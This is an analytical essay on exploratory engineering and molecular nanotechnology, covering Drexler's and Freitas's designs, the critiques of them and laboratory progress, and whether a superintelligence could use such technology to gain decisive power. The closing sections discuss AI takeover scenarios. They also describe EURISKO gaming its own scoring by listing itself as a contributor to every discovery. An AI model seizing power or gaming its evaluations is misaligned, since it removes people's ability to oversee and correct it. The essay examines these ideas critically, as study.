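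The rod design still depends on molecular manufacturing. Its heat estimate also covers only the losses Drexler knew to look for, but at this level a forgotten loss would have to be fairly large to matter.

In 1996 Merkle and Drexler proposed "helical logic", in which a rotating electric field carries single electrons along spiral paths and the presence of one electron steers another. They estimated that it would produce roughly 10,000 times less heat per operation than the earlier rod design, though they noted that the figure needed further analysis. The estimate is less safe as a bound because an overlooked source of heat would matter far more. If that source gave off 1 per cent as much heat as the rods, it would raise the rod computer's total by 1 per cent, but it would be 100 times the total calculated for helical logic.

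The lower figure also assumes a machine cooled to about one degree above absolute zero. Removing one joule of heat at that temperature and releasing it at room temperature takes at least about 300 joules of work, so even with a perfect refrigerator the advantage shrinks from 10,000 times to about 30. Helical logic may well be possible, but the figure for the rods is more reliable. Mechanical designs have also developed further. Freitas's list of publications, *Nanomedicine, Nanorobotics, Nanofactories, Molecular Assemblers and Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, includes a paper he wrote with Merkle, Tad Hogg and others on mechanical computers that use only links and rotary joints.

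### Freitas's limit on growth

Drexler also estimated how fast a molecular factory could work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that his 1992 design weighed about a kilogram and could make a kilogram of products in about an hour. If it could make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour. The estimate is a lower bound on speed, so pessimistic assumptions make it more likely to hold.

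Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked the opposite question of how fast, at most, the runaway replicators of Drexler's "gray goo" scenario could multiply. If even the fastest took a long time, people would be able to notice and respond. He concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection. That reassurance requires an upper bound on speed that holds for every design.

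Freitas made the mistake in his treatment of machines that spread through the air. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler had assumed that a single radiation strike disables a whole subassembly. Freitas, citing Drexler, assumed that the machine fails as soon as ultraviolet light breaks one chemical bond anywhere inside it. A machine that fragile needs a thick shield, which sets its minimum size. In his model, a machine's copying time is proportional to its size, so this assumption limited how fast the machines could copy themselves.

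The assumption was cautious for Drexler's purpose, because if real machines can survive a hundred broken bonds, a machine built to his plan works better than he promised. It was reckless for Freitas's, because a tougher machine could use a thinner shield, be smaller and copy itself faster than the supposed maximum. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, made this objection within weeks in *Re*, a message to a mailing list that was discussing Freitas's work. He called the assumption conservative for a proof that nanomachines can exist but "extremely non-conservative" for a limit on how fast they reproduce, and suggested redoing the calculation with 1,000 or 10,000 broken bonds, or even more.

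The following year, Yudkowsky (2001) turned the objection into a general rule in *Neutrons and nanotech*, writing that "you can't just move 'conservative' assumptions from one domain to another" without checking that they are still conservative there. He also doubted whether Drexler's assumption was conservative in every respect, even in its original domain. It was pessimistic about how easily radiation would damage a subassembly, but it took for granted that the damaged part would stop working. A part that kept working and produced distorted components might be worse.

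For the two-stage rocket, pessimistic assumptions such as heavy empty stages gave a lower bound on payload of 2.6 per cent of liftoff mass. Those assumptions don't give an upper bound for hydrogen rockets, since the Delta IV Heavy carried about 4 per cent.

Mixing the two kinds of input is no better. Combining the heavy stages with the highest exhaust speed that energy conservation allows, 5.2 km/s, and the bare 9.4 km/s needed to reach orbit gives about 9 per cent. This figure lies somewhere between the true bounds. It doesn't show that 9 per cent is achievable, because no real engine reaches 5.2 km/s, or that more is impossible, because lighter stages would carry more. Every uncertain input has to take the value that makes the device perform worse for a lower bound, and better for an upper bound.

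Freitas's estimate for airborne machines mixed its inputs in just this way:

| Input | Freitas's choice | If real machines differ, they would be |
|---|---|---|
| Working parts inside the shield | The smallest he thought possible | Slower |
| Shield material | Probably the best absorber available | Slower |
| Tolerance of damage | One broken bond is fatal | Faster |
| Strength of ultraviolet light | A cautious value from Drexler | Faster |
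| Energy used to build each kilogram | Typical of designs that make no effort to save it | Faster |

The first two choices are appropriate for calculating a limit on speed, and the last three for proving that the machines could work. Freitas nonetheless described the result as the minimum possible time.

The radiation assumption made less difference than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. Freitas also calculated the smallest size for a machine that survives 100 broken bonds, and it was only about a quarter smaller. Each extra layer of shielding blocks the same fraction of the remaining light, so a machine that tolerates a hundred times more damage can do without only a modest thickness of shielding. In his model, removing the shield entirely would make copying less than five times faster. This is a substantial error in a claimed limit, but it would not cut the copying time from days to seconds.

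The energy input mattered far more. The programmer Hal Finney had raised it the day before Yudkowsky's message. Freitas estimated that the whole process would take about 20 months if it went slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C. He assumed that building each kilogram of machinery gives off 100 million joules of heat, and the time is proportional to that heat. Finney (2000) pointed out in *Freitas on Gray Goo* that Drexler had given this number for systems in which saving energy was not a main aim. Plants already do better, at 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 million possible in theory. Finney calculated that with 10 million, Freitas's faster seven-month scenario would shrink to about three weeks.

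Freitas's abstract restricts the 20-month estimate to "current and foreseeable" designs, and he argued that early molecular machinery was unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve. The estimate is reasonable for early machines, but it cannot support a general conclusion that there will be time to respond, because later machines could be a thousand times more efficient if Drexler's theoretical figure is right.

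The radiation assumption had fewer defenders. Robert Bradbury, who had circulated Freitas's work on the list, replied to Yudkowsky that a powerful ion beam or a propane torch would destroy any nanomachine. That is true of deliberate attack, but Freitas's limit depended on ordinary sunlight. Asked whether anyone had simulated radiation damage in designs specified atom by atom, Bradbury (2000) said in *Re* that he knew of nobody who had. Eighteen months later he wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker remarks that "we" know mature nanotechnology to be very sensitive to radiation. Drexler had made this assumption for safety, but the speaker presents it as a known fact about the machines.

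In his reply, Yudkowsky cited living cells as evidence that self-copying machinery can tolerate damage, since they keep working after a great many small errors. He thought designers could build the same tolerance into diamond-like machines. Nobody has demonstrated that, and stiff structures may be harder to protect than proteins. But because Freitas was claiming a limit, he needed a reason why no design could tolerate damage, and cells are good evidence that no such general reason exists.

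Energy conservation can provide a true limit. A solar-powered machine that makes diamond from the carbon dioxide in the air must take in at least 33 million joules per kilogram, the energy that burning the diamond would release. Freitas's formula for solar-powered copying used 100 million joules per kilogram and assumed that half of the machine's surface collected light and converted a tenth of it into useful work. A limit on all such machines has to assume the minimum energy, light collection over the whole surface and perfect conversion. For a machine of a given size, those changes alone allow copying about 60 times faster than his formula did. A limit that covers machines of every size would also need a minimum possible size, which the smallest design anyone has thought of so far cannot establish.

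## Testing the method: its track record and the dispute over molecular manufacturing

Finney and Yudkowsky found the faults in Freitas's growth limit by checking his inputs, without doing an experiment. It is harder to judge a whole machine before anyone can build it. A reader can look at how earlier designs of the same kind turned out, and at whether the designers have good answers to objections from experts in the relevant science.

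### Designs that came true, and one that has not

Exploratory engineers like to cite space travel as a precedent. According to *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 41 years passed between Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper and the first rocket to rise above 100 kilometres, the usual boundary of space. The British writer Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communication satellites was about 19 years early.

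Clarke's plan needed only simple physics. The further out a satellite is, the longer it takes to circle the Earth, and at about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre it takes a day. A satellite in such an orbit over the equator therefore stays above the same spot. It has a view of about 42 per cent of the Earth's surface, so three can relay signals almost everywhere except near the poles. Clarke expected his stations to carry crews, but electronics soon made crews unnecessary. His calculation still held, because it concerned what such a system could do, however engineers built it.

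The same essay warns that its examples are selected, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Nobody has a complete list of attempts. It is also hard to say what would count as a failure. The fact that nobody has built a design doesn't refute the lower bound it was meant to establish. A clear failure would require someone to build the machine to plan and find that it didn't work, and people seldom spend the money to build a doubtful design. So the record can easily contain several clear successes and hardly any clear failures, even if many of the designs were bad.

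The space elevator is one of the undecided cases. It would be a cable reaching from the ground to beyond the height of Clarke's satellites, which vehicles could climb into orbit. According to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review the US Congress requested, Drexler's work may belong to the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's paper and current studies of space elevators.

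The cable has to hold up its own weight, so it must be thickest at the height of Clarke's satellites and taper towards the ground. If the material has density ρ and can bear a stress σ, the ratio of the thickest cross-section to the one at the ground is

e^(ρE/σ)

where E is about 48 million joules per kilogram, the energy needed to lift a kilogram from the ground to that height, allowing for the Earth's rotation. For Kevlar the ratio is about 260 million, which is hopeless. For a cable of carbon nanotubes that could bear 50 billion pascals it is only about 3.5. Laboratories have measured strengths of that order in very short nanotubes, but nobody has made a long cable that comes close. Tsiolkovsky's rocket needed better versions of things that engineers already had, whereas the elevator needs a material that exists only in tiny samples. Molecular manufacturing is somewhere in between. Diamond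 is a familiar material, but nobody knows how to assemble it into gears.

### Garfinkel and the chemists

For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) took Drexler's ideas to chemists at MIT and published their objections in *Whole Earth Review*. Drexler replied in the same issue. Robert Silby, a chemistry professor, objected that molecules are not rigid, because they vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that every object vibrates and machines work anyway, so what matters is how large the vibrations are. He had already calculated them for his mechanical computer and for assembler arms.

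Garfinkel worried instead that the arm could easily pick up a lone atom but might not have enough energy to let go, because lone atoms are so reactive that they stick to almost anything. Drexler replied that assemblers' tools would usually carry small reactive groups of atoms rather than lone atoms. He said a typical operation might add three atoms to the workpiece while removing one. He admitted that he had sometimes used language that suggested otherwise.

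Garfinkel also asked how the machine would find its raw materials. He argued that it couldn't see them, because that would take X-rays, which would break the machine apart. Drexler agreed that it couldn't see them. He expected the arm to take parts from something like a conveyor belt, where their positions are already known. The belt would get its supplies from the surrounding liquid through pockets, each shaped to catch one kind of molecule, much as enzymes do. Random motion would bring molecules to the entrance, and machinery would control them from there on. This answer is reasonable, but it adds a sorting system that must keep out nearly every unwanted molecule, and every later step relies on it.

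The most specific criticism came from Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist. He noticed that the design for the rod computer contained a kind of four-carbon ring that he thought couldn't exist. Chemists call these rings unstable because two of them react as soon as they meet, even at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler answered that rings fixed inside a machine never meet. He telephoned Danheiser, who, by Drexler's account, agreed. The same kind of ring survives at room temperature when bulky side groups keep other molecules away from it.

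Garfinkel was still dissatisfied, and he had a point. Even if he proved that one arrangement of atoms would fall apart, he wrote, Drexler could draw another and ask about that one instead. This is fair when arguing for a lower bound, but the new design has to pass its own checks, and a design nobody has drawn yet is not evidence. Drexler also said he had been careful to distinguish his designs from predictions. Garfinkel, who disliked Drexler's habit of writing about what nanotechnology "will" do, thought the distinction should appear as a footnote to every structure Drexler published.

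### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, was Drexler's most famous critic. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he named two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". In a chemical reaction, every atom is pulled by its neighbours. To control the reaction fully, Smalley reasoned, a robot would need a finger for each atom nearby. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit, and the atoms they handled would stick to them. He made his fullest case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), whose subheading predicts that such robots will "never" arrive.

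Drexler replied in 2003 that no proposal of his contained such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. In a second letter, *Toward closure*, he explained that the aim is to control where each atom ends up in the product, as ordinary chemical synthesis does, rather than to grip all of that atom's neighbours at once. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to the same neighbours, so they need no separate support.

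*Chemical & Engineering News* then published four letters between the two men as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but raised a new objection. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel, copper or most other materials of modern technology.

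Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would hold the reacting molecules in the right orientation, where they would collide more than a trillion times a second, and would keep them away from anything else they might react with. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer. Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list".

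Drexler's argument about fingers was much stronger than Smalley's. Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was also weak, since some enzymes work in other solvents and manufacturers grow diamond from hot gas with no liquid present. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler reported in 2004 that he had found scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none who would endorse his claim about water.

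The short list of reactions is a much better objection, because it doesn't depend on fingers or water. Drexler answered that if one reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the conditions or choose another target. That works only if some set of reactions can make every part of the factory, including the tools. Freitas and Merkle later worked out such a set on paper, with nine tools that could build diamond structures and renew one another. If that set worked, a short list would be enough. But their evidence came from computer models, and Smalley doubted what would happen in the laboratory.

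Smalley also concluded that robots that copy themselves were impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his two finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to copying; cells copy themselves without robot arms.

The exchange had more influence than its content deserved. Open Philanthropy found that when Britain's Royal Society dismissed molecular manufacturing in a report, it cited only this exchange, one paper Drexler co-wrote, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

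### Jones on heat, surfaces and biology

Richard Jones argued on his blog, Soft Machines, that Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains no obvious violation of physical law, but that its proponents seriously underestimate how hard the machines would be to make. When *IEEE Spectrum* published an article by Jones in 2008, the subtitle went further and said that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", according to the Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*.

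In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones sums up Drexler's argument from biology. Cells work remarkably well despite their soft, unpromising materials and the accidents of evolution, so engineers who can choose the best materials ought to do much better. Jones doubted the conclusion because cells are well suited to their surroundings. In water, surfaces cling to each other strongly, and other molecules constantly knock small objects about, which is called Brownian motion. Cells use both effects. Random motion brings matching molecules together until they stick in the right arrangement, and a Brownian motor turns random jostling into one-way movement by blocking backward steps. In notes of a conversation, Open Philanthropy (2014) gives this as Jones's reason for being more optimistic about soft materials such as DNA.

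Birds proved Kelvin wrong about flight, but *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) points out that aeroplanes work on different principles and that machines that flap like birds are far less capable. Cells are similar evidence about molecular machinery. They don't prove that Drexler's kind of machinery works, or that nobody can do better than cells.

The effect of heat is easier to settle, because a calculation shows when it matters. Heat makes a part wander from its intended position by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where s is the stiffness of its support. At room temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. Drexler wanted to position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and this part would miss by more than that about once in a million tries. At 20 newtons per metre, it would miss a few times in a trillion, and at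 0.1 newtons per metre, it would miss more often than not.

So Jones's objection is decisive against soft machines that are supposed to work like factory robots, but much weaker against stiff ones. *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that scanning probe microscopes, which scan a surface with an extremely sharp point, already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. Heat therefore doesn't rule out precise positioning, though the microscope's tip sits on a large, stiff instrument and not on an arm a hundred nanometres long.

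Surface atoms pose a different problem. They lack at least one of the four neighbours that an atom inside a diamond has, and they often rearrange themselves to make up for the missing bonds. Jones observed that the outer layers of a very small diamond sphere turn spontaneously into graphite. A proposed counterexample from the LessWrong discussion is adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond structure with hydrogen atoms on its spare bonds, which can melt at 270°C and crystallise again unharmed.

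Hydrogen would protect a finished gear in the same way. But it wouldn't protect the tip of a tool in use, which has to be bare and reactive, or the spot on the workpiece where the next atoms will go. Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* puts the stability of such small structures first among its questions, and Jones asked for frequent checks of the simulations against reality. He praised Drexler and a colleague for using good quantum chemistry to design a tool tip.

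Jones also objected that many vital components in *Nanosystems* are "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism, and that the route from soft protein machines to hard diamond ones is unclear. He expected nanotechnology to bring its greatest benefits in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond matters less. That last point is an economic judgement and has no bearing on whether the machines would work.

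### What the National Academies thought calculation could settle

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, examined whether it was feasible to build complex things from molecules. It found this hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in an experiment. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but said that modelling can show that a structure is stable without showing how to build it. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing would eventually be able to carry out, or what speeds, error rates and energy efficiencies it would reach.

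This only partly addressed Drexler's argument, because a lower bound does not require a forecast of how well the best factory will perform. Open Philanthropy noted that the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the committee's objection that experiments were missing does weaken the lower bound. Drexler needed an uncertainty set wide enough to contain the true behaviour of his tools, and without measurements it is hard to know how wide that is.

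Error rates are a good example. The committee explained that the chance of at least one mistake in a product grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A ribosome adds a wrong amino acid about once in 10,000 steps, which is good enough for a protein a few hundred amino acids long. If a factory built Freitas's 18-billion-atom respirocyte with one step per atom and the same error rate, the respirocyte would contain about 1.8 million mistakes. To average only one mistake, the factory would need an error rate of one in 18 billion. Cells and factories check for mistakes and discard bad parts, and Drexler planned to use spare parts as well. A full design therefore has to include methods for finding and tolerating errors, as well as for placing atoms.

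The committee advised funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory, which is sensible whatever one thinks of Drexler's designs.

### What experimenters have moved

The committee reviewed some of the early experiments, and others have followed. All of them used scanning probe microscopes:

| Year | Experimenters | What they did | Surface | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Eigler and Schweizer, IBM | Dragged 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM" | Nickel, near absolute zero | Weak attraction to the tip |
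| 1994 | Lyding's group, Illinois | Removed chosen hydrogen atoms | Silicon | Electric current |
| 2000 | Hla and colleagues | Carried out every step of a simple reaction that joins two molecules | Copper, very cold | Current and the tip |
| 2003 | Schofield and colleagues, Australia | Put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites | Silicon | Current, then ordinary chemistry |
| 2003 | Oyabu and colleagues, Osaka | Removed single silicon atoms and put them back | Silicon, about −195°C | Force alone |
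| 2008 | Sugimoto and colleagues, Osaka | Exchanged atoms between tip and surface to write "Si" | Tin on silicon, room temperature | Force alone |

The two Osaka experiments come closest to mechanosynthesis, because force from the tip made and broke strong bonds. They show that a machine can do this in at least some cases. The other experiments show precise control, but xenon atoms are only weakly attached to nickel, and breaking a bond with electric current is different from breaking it with force.

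The speeds are far below Drexler's. Sugimoto's group placed about a dozen atoms in an hour and a half, or one every seven or eight minutes. At that rate, a single tip would take about 260,000 years to place the atoms of one respirocyte. *Nanosystems* proposes devices that each perform more than a million operations per second, which is several hundred million times faster.

If such devices were possible, a factory would need little machinery to use them. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. To place them one at a time in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need 5 × 10¹⁵ arms, each working a million times a second. Drexler told Garfinkel that an arm would probably contain about a million atoms, so all the arms together would weigh about a tenth of a gram. The high output of his factory depends almost entirely on the speed of each arm, which is the figure furthest from what experimenters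 have achieved.

Diamond has turned out to be a particularly difficult surface. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, designed a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms on a diamond-like cage. The tool would press the pair onto a diamond surface and leave it there when it pulled away. Simulations showed that the pair would bond readily to the surface, but leaving it there was harder, because it was at least as likely to come away with the tool. The tool left the pair behind in one of five early simulated attempts. In a later, more sophisticated simulation, it succeeded every time.

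Only one experimental team tried to do this work for the collaboration. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the proposal in detail in 2004 and then agreed to test it. His group began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but obtained only a few poor images of the surface. A probe tip easily loses its atomic sharpness. On silicon, the experimenter can restore it by pressing the tip gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal for repair and then back. Good diamond surfaces are also laborious to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C produces large flat areas.

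The group switched to silicon and had more success, using force from the tip to flip surface atoms between two positions. Its experience is evidence about the route to molecular manufacturing and about how easily theorists overlook a practical obstacle. It is not evidence against the calculated reaction, because the group never got as far as placing carbon on diamond. The collaboration had hoped to assemble complex structures by 2023 and sell factories by 2030. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

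In 2025 a team that included Freitas and Merkle reported a way around part of the problem. They attached specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to examine the tip, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The molecules then repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms off the tip. Drexler and Merkle had long proposed a tool that strips hydrogen in this way to prepare a surface for new atoms. The experiment makes that step credible and helps with the problem of not knowing the tip's shape, but it did not build anything.

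### Proteins and DNA

The soft route, which Drexler prefers, has moved faster. In 1981 he argued, correctly, that designing proteins would be easier than predicting how natural ones fold. David Baker's team at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature in 2003, about 17 years before an AI system could predict most natural folds accurately. Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and two developers of that system shared the rest. By 2026 designers were also making new enzymes, although natural ones usually work faster.

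DNA has also become a building material. In DNA origami, short strands pin a long strand into a chosen shape, and the pieces reach their places by random motion. Works in Progress describes a proposal by the scientist Adam Marblestone and others to use such structures as the frame and moving parts of a molecular 3D printer. The printer would position small rigid molecules as building blocks. Chemists at the University of Manchester have made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down in response to changes in acidity.

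Some of the old objections are weaker as a result. Smalley asked where a nanoscale machine would get its enzymes, but designers can now make proteins to order. Garfinkel thought each molecular fragment would need its own tool, but computers make it much quicker to design one. Jones's favoured route has also produced working devices, as he expected.

Other objections still stand. Jones doubted that soft machines could build the hard ones, and nobody has made a protein or DNA machine that builds a strongly bonded solid by adding reactive molecules one after another. Human ribosomes add about two amino acids a second, which is much faster than a laboratory synthesiser's one bond every two and a half minutes but still about 500,000 times slower than the rate in *Nanosystems*. Smalley's short list remains short in practice, because experimenters have carried out only a handful of reactions by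 pushing single atoms together.

### Signs of a weak design

A reader without a laboratory can still look for places where the argument depends on an untested model. The same germanium tool failed four times out of five in one simulation and never in another, so much of the result came from the model. Common methods of calculating how molecules behave are also often poor at estimating the weak attraction between surfaces that touch without bonding, as many of Drexler's moving parts do. A margin protects against such an error only if someone has measured how large the error can be in similar cases.

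Another sign is a part that works alone but fails near other parts. In simulations, the germanium tool was stable by itself, but two tools that met face to face bonded to each other, and a tool that touched the side of another tore off hydrogen and became useless. A single experiment could avoid both accidents, but a factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ tools would have to prevent them all the time. Air would probably cause the same trouble, so the tools also need an excellent vacuum.

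Alternatives can share a dependency too. Drexler's calculations of accuracy and speed rely on stiffness. With a soft material, parts miss their targets, supplies arrive by random motion, and the machine needs constant repair, much as a cell does. People who expect molecular manufacturing to succeed often reply to the failure on diamond, correctly, that there are vastly more materials to try. But a designer who gives up diamond can choose another stiff solid and face a similar problem of working with its surface, or choose a soft one and no longer be able to rely on Drexler's calculations.

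A design may also have no account of how anyone would make the device, which matters a great deal when someone uses it to argue about what will happen in the world. A public list of unsolved problems helps, because without one a reader can't tell whether the designers have solved a problem or never noticed it. The Nanofactory Collaboration has kept such a list since 2001. It includes the concerns that Moriarty and Jones raised, and the Collaboration describes it as almost certainly incomplete.

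## The argument from possible machines to superintelligent power

Nobody has settled whether molecular manufacturing would work. Writers on AI risk have used it all the same, because they want to know how much power a superintelligence could gain, and Drexler's designs are among the few detailed studies of a technology far beyond ours. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Physics permits some technology that is far more powerful than anything we have.
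2. A superintelligence would be at least as good an engineer as the people who sketched that technology.
3. The work that remains is mostly thinking.
4. So a superintelligence could obtain that technology, or something better.
5. So its power would be at least as great as that technology would give it.

Exploratory engineering supports step 1, but only as far as the models behind the designs are sound. Step 2 is almost true by the definition of superintelligence, but it is too weak as worded. Drexler, Freitas and Merkle worked on these designs for decades without building any of the machines, so an engineer who only equalled them might not build one either. The argument needs a much better engineer, and it needs better engineering to be what is missing. Step 3 supplies that, but it needs a different kind of evidence, because a design describes the finished machine and step 3 is about how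 to build it.

Steps 4 and 5 are conclusions, but each adds an assumption. Step 4 assumes that the AI can get whatever equipment it still needs once the thinking is done. Step 5 assumes that nobody else has the technology, or a good defence against it.

### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument is in Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition of his 1986 book. Drexler distinguished AI that deals with the physical world from AI that deals with people. He thought the first kind would matter more in the race to molecular machines and might be easier to build, because it doesn't have to pass for human.

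His best example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that improved its own rules of thumb. Lenat gave it a battle simulator and the 200 pages of rules for a naval war game. EURISKO designed and tested fleets overnight, and Lenat discarded the bad ones in the morning. At the 1981 national tournament the other players laughed at the resulting fleet, then lost to it. Lenat won again in 1982 under changed rules, and the organisers told him they would cancel the competition if he entered and won a third time. He gave the program about 40 per cent of the credit.

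Drexler expected later programs to design molecular machines in much the same way. They would bring the first assembler sooner, and the advance that followed would be larger because many designs would already be ready. Assemblers would then build faster computers for the design software, until many technologies reached the limits set by natural law.

Drexler, the founder of exploratory engineering, was more careful about AI than about assemblers. He claimed the same confidence about assemblers that rocket engineers had once had about reaching the Moon, but he thought programming genuine AI would take new science, which "places it beyond firm projection". He therefore left machine minds out of exploratory engineering, with one exception. He thought engineers could eventually copy a brain's circuits without understanding how it thinks, and that the copy could run about a million times faster,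 since electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals.

He pictured this machine as a water-cooled block the size of a coffee mug that would draw 15 megawatts and do a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds. The numbers are consistent. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is about 2,800 hours, and three tonnes of water a minute would carry away 15 megawatts by warming about 70°C. But assemblers would have to build the block, so it can't help explain how anyone gets the first assembler.

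Yudkowsky (2006) reversed the order of the argument in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008 in a volume co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He began with an AI that already thinks much faster and better than people, and asked how it could affect the physical world at a similar pace. It would need what he called rapid infrastructure, a means of acting quickly and on a large scale. He counted molecular nanotechnology as one such means because its basic operations are fast and atoms are precise, plentiful parts.

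He sketched one route by which an AI might get it in about a week, and added that he was only describing what he could think of himself. If one route was blocked, the AI would choose another. An AI that got it first could remake the world before anyone had time to respond.

Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligence might differ from us in more than speed. He quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A wolf can't understand how a gun works, or what effort goes into making one, and Yudkowsky thought the gap between us and a superintelligence might be similar. He conceded that this comparison doesn't lend itself to detailed stories, which makes it hard to derive a lower bound from it, since that requires a definite design.

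Anissimov and Mijic put the case to a wider public in a series for *GOOD*. Michael Anissimov was then media director of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. People often asked him whether the slower humans around a superintelligence would hold it back. He answered that it could build factories that copy themselves and so stop depending on human industry. His present-day example was RepRap, a 3D printer that could make practically all of its own parts. But RepRap couldn't make computer chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world, and a person had to assemble it. On step 3, Anissimov said he would "bet" that smarter minds could make much faster progress towards molecular factories.

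Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the fullest version in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that cells show what molecular machines can do, that evolution is a poor designer, and that Drexler's calculations already go well beyond biology despite their cautious assumptions. On step 3, they write that the engineering seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect testing to take very long. On step 5, they allow that a superintelligence might prefer some other technology, but expect the outcome to be "at least that decisive".

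They caution that a technology can be possible in principle even if early smarter-than-human systems could not build anything close to it, and they call it only their best guess that a superintelligence could work out how to build it. They also say that the book's case does not depend on nanotechnology. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without it, and the book's takeover story leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom.

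### Is the rest mostly thinking?

Drexler argued that the need for experiments would slow AI systems doing engineering less than one might expect. Engineers test so much today because they can't predict exactly how ordinary materials will behave, such as a new alloy after ten million bends. Assemblers would make every part to an exact specification, so designers could calculate more and test less. When they did need a test, they could build the apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

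This is a good argument about a world that already has assemblers. Someone defending step 3 has to explain how the AI would get to assemblers using the hard-to-control materials we have now.

EURISKO's victories show what thinking can do in ideal conditions, where the rule book settled how every ship behaved and the program could test fleets without building anything. The rules of chemistry are also known, because the equations of quantum mechanics govern how atoms bond, but the work of solving them exactly grows steeply with the number of particles. *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post by a materials researcher, raised this difficulty and questioned the use of nanotechnology in arguments about "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for humanity.

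Chemists therefore use approximations, which can give conflicting results, as they did for Freitas and Merkle's germanium tool. A superintelligence could probably devise better approximations, but it would still need measurements to learn how far to trust them in untested cases.

A more powerful search can make an inaccurate model more misleading, because a program that searches for the highest-scoring design also finds mistakes in the scoring. This happened in EURISKO, where one rule of thumb got the top rating by listing itself as a contributor to every valuable discovery. An AI that searched billions of molecular designs in a flawed simulator would tend to pick designs that scored well because of the flaws. A careful designer can guard against this by choosing structures that work under every plausible version of the physics, as Drexler did with his stiff solids, but such structures are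 very hard to make.

The best evidence for step 3 comes from proteins. Software now predicts most natural protein folds accurately, which for many proteins replaces months or years of laboratory work. But the software was trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Nobody knows whether designing molecular machines would require a comparable number of measurements, or how many of those chemists have already published.

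Even if step 3 is true, the word "mostly" leaves a gap. A project that is 99 per cent thinking can still stall if the last 1 per cent needs a tool that does not exist. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a related objection to designing an assembler early, which is that even a complete and validated design would not speed development while experimenters lack the means to build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by noting that the first tool already exists. Ribosomes make proteins, and proteins can hold and join other kinds of molecules, so an AI could use proteins to make better tools, and then use those to make others. This explains where the process might start, but it doesn't remove Jones's doubt about whether soft machines could ever build hard ones, which concerns later steps.

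### What "at least" requires

Yudkowsky and Soares write that *Nanosystems* sets a technological lower bound that is "very high in absolute terms". A lower bound concerns the best device in some class, so it matters which class we mean. Let P be the set of all devices that physics permits, and let R be the much smaller set within an AI's reach, given its tools and materials. Write v(d) for the power that a device d would give its owner. If Drexler's design d₀ would work, then

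max { v(d) : d in P } ≥ v(d₀)

Exploratory engineering can show this much. The argument about superintelligence needs a different statement:

max { v(d) : d in R } ≥ v(d₀)

This follows only if d₀, or something equally powerful, is in R. Physics can permit machines far more powerful than any that people can yet build. In 1903, for example, it permitted a rocket that could put at least 2.6 per cent of its liftoff mass into orbit, on the pessimistic figures for hydrogen and oxygen, but no one could build a rocket that could put anything into orbit.

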